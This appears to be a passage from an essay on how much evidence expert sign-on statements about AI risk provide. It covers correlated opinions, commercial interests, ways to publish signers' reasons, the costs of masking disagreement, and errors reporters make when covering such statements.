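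Suppose 1,000 experts each estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and any two of their errors have a correlation of 0.1. This is a weak correlation, in which a tenth of the variance in their errors comes from something they all share, such as the same influential papers. Averaging the estimates cancels most of the personal errors but not the shared ones. The average of *n* experts' estimates is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.1) independent estimates, which is about 9.9 for 1,000 experts.

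The first hundred experts provide as much evidence as nine independent ones, and a million would provide no more than ten. Once a statement has a few hundred signatures from the same community, more names add very little evidence about whether it is true. They may still show that the view is popular, which matters for common knowledge and politics.

Nobody knows the real correlation among AI researchers' opinions, but it is unlikely to be zero. *Expert Disagreement* (2017) observes that even experts' opinions are mostly second-hand, since many experts haven't read the key studies and rely on what other experts say about those studies. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence of dependence could assume experts are independent. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field very often share an influence even if they never influence each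 other directly.

On Goldman's account, the number of experts on each side still matters. If almost all experts are on one side, and a novice has reason to think that they are somewhat reliable and somewhat independent, she can reasonably side with them. In a more even split, the smaller group may have the better evidence. Five independent experts, each with a ratio of 2.3, have a combined ratio of 69, compared with only 2.3 for 1,000 people who all repeat the view of one equally reliable leader. Goldman's example is that a novice needn't believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there are more creationists.

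### How many people could have signed

The number of signatures also depends on the invited pool, meaning everyone who could have signed, including those who declined or never replied. Suppose the organisers of a statement write to 20,000 researchers, of whom 6% would sign if the statement were true and 3% if it were false. They would collect about 1,200 names if it is true and about 600 if it is false. The headline "hundreds of experts sign" would be accurate in either case, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

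A reader who doesn't know the size of the pool of potential signers can't tell what share of it signed, because 600 names could be 3% of 20,000 people or 6% of 10,000. The count then mostly measures how many people the organisers reached and, if the statement stays open for months, how long they kept asking.

This problem is separate from dependence, and would remain even if every researcher made up her own mind.

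### Commercial interest

Signatures from company employees have another possible explanation. Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), an article about *Pacing the Frontier* on a Chinese business site, notes that regulation would make it harder to enter frontier AI development and so help the biggest companies protect their position. If so, their employees might support regulation even while thinking the danger is small.

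Some facts fit this explanation. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that senior executives signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. OpenAI's role also makes the signatures from the company less independent, since some employees were endorsing a text their employer had helped write.

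Interests can bias sincere experts as well as liars. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap could arise because companies fund studies of drugs they expect to succeed, but it is large enough to worry anyone who has to rely on company-funded experts. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is even harder for a novice to detect. For example, researchers may habitually overstate their results to outsiders because the field needs funding. AI companies have a similar reason to describe their technology as powerful, and warning about its dangers is one way to do so.

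Signatures provide less evidence when some employees would sign for commercial reasons whether or not the statement is true. If employees would sign with probability 0.7 when a statement is true and 0.3 when it is false, a signature has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If half of them would sign in any case, the probabilities rise to 0.85 and 0.65, and the ratio falls to 1.3.

The usual reply is that some signers are acting against their interest. Suppose half of the employees would refuse to sign in any case because a slowdown could reduce the value of their shares. The probabilities of signing then halve to 0.35 and 0.15, but the ratio is still 2.3. An interest in refusing makes the list shorter but doesn't weaken the signatures on it. They may even count for more, if people need better evidence before they do something that could cost them money. For persuading sceptics, *Expert Disagreement*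 similarly recommends finding an expert who leans the other way.

It is hard to say which kind of interest most signers of *Pacing the Frontier* have. A slowdown could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from newcomers, but it could also delay the products their investors are paying for. Huxiu lists among the signers' employers Mistral and Thinking Machines, smaller companies that have little to gain from rules that protect the largest ones. Huxiu also accepts that signers have seen AI's abilities grow faster than people can check and fix the results. But signers give up very little for now by asking for government work on tools, so few of these signatures are strong examples of people acting against their interest.

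A missing signature is no easier to interpret. Willison pointed out that Anthropic's name was missing from a July 2026 letter on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such models compete with the ones Anthropic sells. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also says he fears that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Competition and fear of misuse would both lead Anthropic not to sign, so its absence isn't evidence for one over the other.

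A better test is whether people with opposite interests agree. Axios observed that the campaign for a slowdown began with AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres, and that company co-founders and chief scientists later joined it. The wish to keep competitors out could explain the executives' support but not the sceptics'. But the sceptics have interests of their own, and people who don't want a data centre next door would probably support a slowdown whatever they thought about extinction.

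### Whether varied reasons add weight

Signers' differing reasons could make a statement more credible or less. They could make it more credible because signers who all give the same reason may have got it from the same source, while those who give different reasons are less likely to be copying one another. If varied reasons indicated that the correlation between experts' errors was 0.01 instead of 0.1, then 1,000 estimates would provide as much evidence as about 91 independent ones instead of ten.

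Different reasons also make the conclusion harder to overturn, because refuting one leaves the others standing. In the pooling example, the three experts each have good evidence about a different route, and the overall chance is 49%. If all three had feared the same route on the same evidence, the reader would have had only one reason to worry, and the overall chance would have been about 22%.

The case for less credible is that each expert may have studied the others' reasons and rejected them. Ada, Ben and Cora, who each reject the other two's fears, show how much this can matter. Suppose a reader initially gives each of their three routes a 20% chance of being real, which makes the overall chance 49%. The researchers judge independently and are each right about any route they have examined 70% of the time. What the reader should conclude depends on what she knows about them:

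| What the reader knows | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 49% |
| All three examined every route, and all signed | 69% |
| Each examined only one route, a different one each, and accepted it | 75% |
| Each examined every route, accepted a different one and rejected the other two | 26% |

In the bottom row, each route has one expert for it and two against. The combined likelihood ratio for each route is 7/3 × 3/7 × 3/7, or about 0.43, so the chance that it is real falls from 20% to just under 10%. The reader should be much less worried than before she consulted anyone, even though all three experts told her AI could be catastrophic.

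The table assumes that the researchers are good at judging routes. If they are more like List's shuttle board, their shared alarm should count for more and their rejections of routes for little. If each would raise the alarm with probability 0.6 when there is a danger and 0.4 when there isn't, but names a route more or less at random, the three signatures have a combined likelihood ratio of 3.4. They raise the overall chance of danger from 49% to 76%, even if the researchers disagree completely about the route.

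Varied reasons are also less independent than they look if they share a premise. Loss of control, misuse and concentration of power might all require AI to become far more capable than it is now. Suppose there is a 40% chance of that, and each route would then independently have a 50% chance of being real. Each route has a 20% chance overall, and the chance that at least one is real is 35%. That chance would be 49% if the three were fully independent, but it is lower because all three are ruled out if AI doesn't become that capable.

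A reader therefore needs to find out whether the signers considered one another's reasons, and what they concluded. The comments on *Pacing the Frontier* don't help much, because most commenters who raise a danger name only one. They may not have studied the other dangers, in which case the variety of reasons is reassuring evidence of independence, or they may have studied them and not been convinced.

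## Running a statement so that signers' reasons are visible

Organisers could collect most of this missing information on the sign-up form. Signers already give their names and jobs, and it would take them another minute or two to say which reasons they accept.

### A mock-up with four premises

Suppose 100 people sign a statement that governments should have the means to slow AI down. The form lists four premises and asks signers to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each. Anyone who answers "yes" also says whether they would still have signed if that premise were false. The organisers publish the totals under the names:

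| Premise | Yes | No | Unsure | Would not have signed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People could lose control of AI | 62 | 14 | 24 | 18 |
| People could use AI to kill millions | 71 | 9 | 20 | 12 |
| AI could let a few people seize power for good | 38 | 30 | 32 | 5 |
| No company will slow down unless its rivals do | 88 | 3 | 9 | 41 |

The bare list would have looked the same if all 100 signers were like Ada, Ben and Cora, who each accept one route to catastrophe and reject the other two. The table shows that at most 23 signers fit this pattern. Anyone who rejects two of the three routes must reject loss of control, misuse or both, and the table records only 14 + 9 = 23 rejections of those two routes.

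A reader can also work out the minimum overlap between premises. Since 71 signers accept the premise about misuse and 88 accept the one about competition, at least 71 + 88 − 100 = 59 accept both. A journalist could therefore write that most signers fear misuse and think companies won't slow down alone, but not that most fear both misuse and loss of control, because the table shows only that at least 33 do.

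The last column shows what the agreement depends on. If someone found a reliable way to control AI, 18 signers would lose their reason for signing, while the other 82 would still want the means to slow down. If companies turned out to be willing to slow down even if their competitors did not, 41 would lose their reason. This statement therefore depends more on a claim about competition than on any particular danger, which readers could not tell from the names alone.

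The totals don't show how many people signed without accepting any of the three routes, which could be anywhere from 0 to 29. Organisers could settle this by publishing each person's set of answers without names, though colleagues might recognise someone with unusual views.

The form has drawbacks too. Some people will give up on a longer form, and others will tick every reason for a request they like, which would exaggerate the agreement. The organisers also choose which reasons to list, so they should leave a space for others. They should keep the totals hidden until signing closes, or later signers may copy earlier ones.

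Organisers can also publish how many people they invited. If they wrote to 400 people, of whom 100 signed, 60 declined and 240 never replied, a reader would know that at least a quarter of those invited support the request. Knowing how many people could have signed also lets outsiders measure dissent. They could do this in 2008, when nearly a third of the roughly 600 physicists working on a detector at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, refused to sign a paper with controversial evidence of unexpected particles. Publishing the number may embarrass the organisers if few of those invited signed, and a statement that anyone can sign has no clear pool.

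### Voting on the text

That example comes from Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017), in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, who ask how co-authors should decide which claims to put in a paper. They separate this from the question of what the group believes, and propose that co-authors should:

1. discuss the claims for as long as they like
2. include each claim that a majority then accepts
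3. publish only if these claims are consistent and the paper includes whatever relevant claims follow from them.

This avoids List and Pettit's impossibility result by giving up universal domain, the requirement that a procedure work for every combination of consistent individual views. If the majority's claims contradict one another, the group publishes no paper. The three judges in the contract case, for example, would have to keep talking or publish nothing.

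Bright and colleagues consider two alternatives to majority voting. They argue that requiring unanimity is too strict for big teams, because few members can assess every part of the work. Giving each expert the final say on her own specialty would let a claim into the paper because of who made it, when she should have to persuade her colleagues. Surprisingly, majority voting means that scientists may sign papers containing claims they reject. Bright and colleagues followed this rule for their own paper, and they confirm in a note on the first page that at least two of the three support every claim.

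Organisers could write a statement's preamble the same way, by circulating draft premises and keeping those that win a majority. They would then find any contradictions before publication. But signing would no longer commit a person to every premise, so the organisers would have to explain this and print the votes. The method also suits a few dozen founding signers better than a thousand people who join after the text is final. Bright and colleagues do not consider meetings that make policy recommendations, where different norms may apply. For a joint statement, it seems best to let a majority choose the premises but require every signer to accept the request.

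### Comments, rounds and reports

Personal comments are the easiest way to show reasons, and they let signers use their own words. They are a poor way to count how many signers hold each reason, because few signers write one and readers may not see them all. The website of *Pacing the Frontier* initially displayed nine of its 76 comments and cut the longer ones short.

In a Delphi process like the one Saeri and colleagues ran, the answers are anonymous, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public. Repeated rounds can also clear up disagreements that arise only because people understood a term differently. A second round might have revealed Schneier's misreading of the extinction statement before he signed it.

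But a Delphi process takes much longer than a sign-up form, and it creates little common knowledge because readers can see the names of many panellists but not what each one thinks. It may not even reveal people's reasons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm, so organisers who want to know which pathways experts have in mind have to ask them.

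A report has room to describe disagreements in full. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) worked with over 100 experts to summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI. The report is part of a series that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts collectively had full discretion over the content.

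Where the experts disagree, the report can present both sides. According to Computer Weekly, it notes that some expect new jobs to offset those lost, while others argue that widespread use of AI would significantly reduce employment and wages. It also gives early evidence suggesting that junior positions in fields such as writing and translation are most at risk.

A sign-on letter shows who agreed but leaves out what they disagree about, while this passage explains the disagreement without showing who is on each side. "Some" and "others" could mean fifty experts each, or ninety-nine and one. A contributor's name doesn't show which view she holds either, because the contributors had discretion over the content as a group. A report also takes far more work than a letter, and a busy official is less likely to read it. Adding a vote count to each disputed passage would combine the advantages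 of both formats.

### Why experts hide their disagreements

Experts who write together often prefer not to publish such counts. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, Beatty (2006) examined how a panel of geneticists weighed the benefits of consensus against those of reporting its disagreements accurately. The US National Academy of Sciences had convened the panel in the 1950s to advise on safe doses of radiation.

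*Of Epistemes and Insects* (Goldstein and Stawkowski, 2026) describes a long debate over the effects of radiation between two geneticists, Hermann Muller, who served on the panel, and Theodosius Dobzhansky. It associates Dobzhansky with the view that mutations are part of natural variation. The panel's 1956 report nevertheless gave a consensus on key questions, such as how many mutations a given dose would probably cause. According to Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, the report left out how much the members disagreed about how to calculate the results and how uncertain they were. The members seem to have omitted this deliberately, for fear of losing their authority on the questions they had been asked to answer.

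Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes two reasons Beatty gives for experts hiding their disagreements. One is paternalism. Experts may think a single message is good for the public, as parents may hide their differences from their children. The other is that open disagreement may make people doubt whether the experts know enough to help. Experts with a good track record can point to it when they disagree, but those without one may feel they have to play down their disputes to gain the public's confidence.

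AI researchers who warn of catastrophe are in the second position, because no such catastrophe has happened and they have no record of predicting one. On Beatty's account, they are therefore likely to be strongly tempted to hide their disagreements. But Overcoming Bias asks whether readers may infer that experts who hide disagreements have a poor record or know less than they pretend.

The geneticists' disagreements eventually became public. In 2015, the toxicologist Edward Calabrese wrote in *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling* that members of the panel had individually estimated how many children in later generations radiation would harm, and that their answers differed enormously. He argued that they kept these estimates from the public because publishing them would have undermined the panel's recommendation to treat even a small dose as adding some risk. In the paper's full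 title, he accuses the panel of having "falsified the research record". The US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation had funded his research on the effects of doses, though he states that they did not fund this paper. Publishing the estimates in 1956 would have weakened the recommendation somewhat, but later critics could not have accused the panel of a cover-up.

### Whether to sign, and what to add

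A signer who agrees with a request but not with all the reasons can attach a note. Ben might write, "I signed because terrorists could use AI to make weapons. I don't expect AI to escape human control." This prevents others from attributing Ada's fears to him, and he can point to it if people later dispute what he meant. But a journalist may quote his doubt and ignore his support. If the organisers don't accept notes, he can post one himself on the day he signs.

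The other option is not to sign. Agnes Callard, the philosopher who objects to using lists of names in place of arguments, refuses to sign any petition, including one in 2019 that opposed withdrawing speaking invitations from philosophers because of their views on sex and gender. "Our job is to persuade by argument, not by wielding influence," she wrote in the New York Times (quoted in Piippo, 2019, *Philosophers Reason, and Reject Belief Imposition*).

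Callard also considers the reply that signers are often experts, whose opinions deserve extra weight. In a passage on the blog UO Matters (2019), she accepts that curious people seek out experts, but only "severally", or one at a time. She writes that a group of experts is "about as conducive to conversation as a firing squad", whereas a single expert offers a chance to learn.

Her critics have offered several replies:

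- **Petitions draw attention to arguments.** A commenter on UO Matters thought this was why people, including philosophers, sign them. Many signers of the pause letter had the same aim.
- **Some disputes aren't debates.** In 2020, Callard extended her view to non-philosophers during a dispute over the New York Times's plan to reveal a blogger's real name. *A reply to Agnes Callard* asked what made her think that the newspaper was arguing at all. If an institution is simply making a decision, people who want to change it may need to show that they are numerous.
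- **Most people can't judge the arguments.** A philosopher can evaluate another philosopher's reasoning, but an official with no training in AI has to rely partly on what experts think. This is the climate science reply that The Faculty Lounge made.

The last reply is the best one for statements on AI risk, but it supports surveys more than petitions. The official needs to know what experts in general think, and a petition names only those on one side. The Outline made the opposite criticism, that petitions aren't political enough because petitioners can only ask nicely for what they demand. A bare list of experts is open to both criticisms, since it contains little argument and exerts little pressure.

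Attaching reasons answers part of Callard's objection. A reader who can see why each person signed can consider the experts one at a time, as she recommends, and disagree with some of them. Someone who accepts her whole argument should still decline to sign, and could publish an essay instead. The essay would convey more than a signature, but probably far fewer people would read it.

### Three errors for reporters to avoid

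The extinction statement says that reducing a risk should be a priority, without saying how large the risk is. Even researchers have treated it as a forecast. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites the statement, together with a survey, as support for "a substantial probability of human extinction", but only the survey contains probabilities. The paper also says that "a plurality of leading figures in AI" from the United States and China signed a statement to the effect that AI is about as risky as nuclear war was in the 1960s. The statement doesn't compare the sizes of the two risks, and nobody has a list of leading figures from which to calculate a plurality. Reporters can avoid such mistakes by quoting the conclusion in full and taking any probabilities from surveys.

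The organiser is usually the easiest person to reach, and often has a press release ready. A reporter can use this material but should attribute it to the organiser by name rather than to all the signers. She should also ask two or three signers who had no part in the drafting why they signed. Their answers won't represent everyone, but they may reveal reasons other than the organiser's.

Not everyone who leaves a statement unsigned opposes it. Callard refused to sign the 2019 petition, but not because she disagreed with its premise, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Philosopher* (2019), a post by a University of Chicago colleague who agreed with the premise and thinks she is wrong about petitions. A reporter who counted her among the petition's opponents would have been mistaken. Other people may never have been invited to sign, or may want a stronger text. A reporter can accurately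 write that all of them "did not sign", but has to ask them before writing "opposes".

These precautions take time and make headlines duller. "Experts call for tools to slow AI" will attract fewer readers than "Experts say AI will kill us", but it describes what the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for.

### The cost of showing disagreement

The main objection to this openness is that it could break up a useful coalition or give opponents an excuse for delay. Climate policy provides some evidence for this. Pham (2018), in *Scientific Consensus and Climate Science Skepticism*, describes how sceptics point to any lack of agreement among scientists, as if expert opinion deserved trust only when it is almost unanimous. A 2014 study found that even modest scientific dissent reduced public support for environmental policy. An AI company that wanted to avoid regulation could likewise advertise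 that 38 of the mock-up's 100 signers don't say that people could lose control of AI.

Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, cites that study but still argues that groups without a consensus should publish a minority report beside the majority's. She thinks fears that this would break up groups are overblown. One of her examples is the Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories tested whether facial expressions affect emotions. The team included supporters and critics of the theory and promised to publish any serious dissent with the results. Members said the promise made them more confident about taking part, and nobody needed to use it. Expert panels at the US National Institutes of Health could also publish minority reports from 1977 to 2013, but produced only three alongside more than 160 consensus reports.

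These groups were trying to answer scientific questions, so their experience may not carry over to a political coalition that includes competing companies. Dang also acknowledges that special interests could use minority reports to spread doubt. She recommends that dissenters sign their names, but says the method may not suit a field that such interests have already captured. Named dissent would be risky for employees of AI companies, many of whom signed *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously. Organisers could reduce the risk by publishing anonymous totals for each premise and asking for names only on longer dissents.

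Hiding disagreement can also cause delay. Dang gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The scientists on its fourth assessment couldn't agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea levels, so they left the figure out, and their projection was well below what scientists later observed. Beatty (2018), in *Consensus*, explains that "consensus" at the IPCC means nobody openly objects, so readers can't tell how far the members agree. Governments saw the milder estimate without learning that some scientists might have expected worse. A statement on AI that keeps only what everyone will sign can understate the danger in the same way.

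Open disagreement may increase trust in what the experts agree on. Dellsén argues that experts who accept an unjustified theory probably agree too easily, so they would tend to agree about other things too. Suppose a reader is 70% confident that a consensus is justified. She thinks experts disagree about related questions 60% of the time when their consensus is justified and 30% of the time when it isn't. Learning that these experts disagree doubles her odds from 7:3 to 14:3, which raises her confidence to 82%.

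Dellsén's argument supports joint statements less than it supports agreement across a whole field, because the signers' agreement results partly from selection. The argument also concerns disagreements over other theories. Signers may instead reject one another's reasons for the conclusion they share, which can make that conclusion less likely.

For most statements, publishing how many signers accept each premise still seems worth the risk that opponents will quote the numbers. An opponent who cites the 38 signers who don't accept the premise about losing control would have to explain why all 38 still asked for the means to slow AI down. The case for publishing counts is weaker when organisers mainly want to create common knowledge and need to gather names quickly, since a list of names is enough for that.

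A coalition that succeeds will eventually have to discuss its reasons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that countries that limit AI development must also decide when it is safe to relax the limits, which requires agreeing on why they imposed the limits. If some countries feared losing control of AI and others feared unemployment, a breakthrough in controlling AI would satisfy only the first group. They would be better off discovering this difference while drafting the agreement than after one of them has resumed development.
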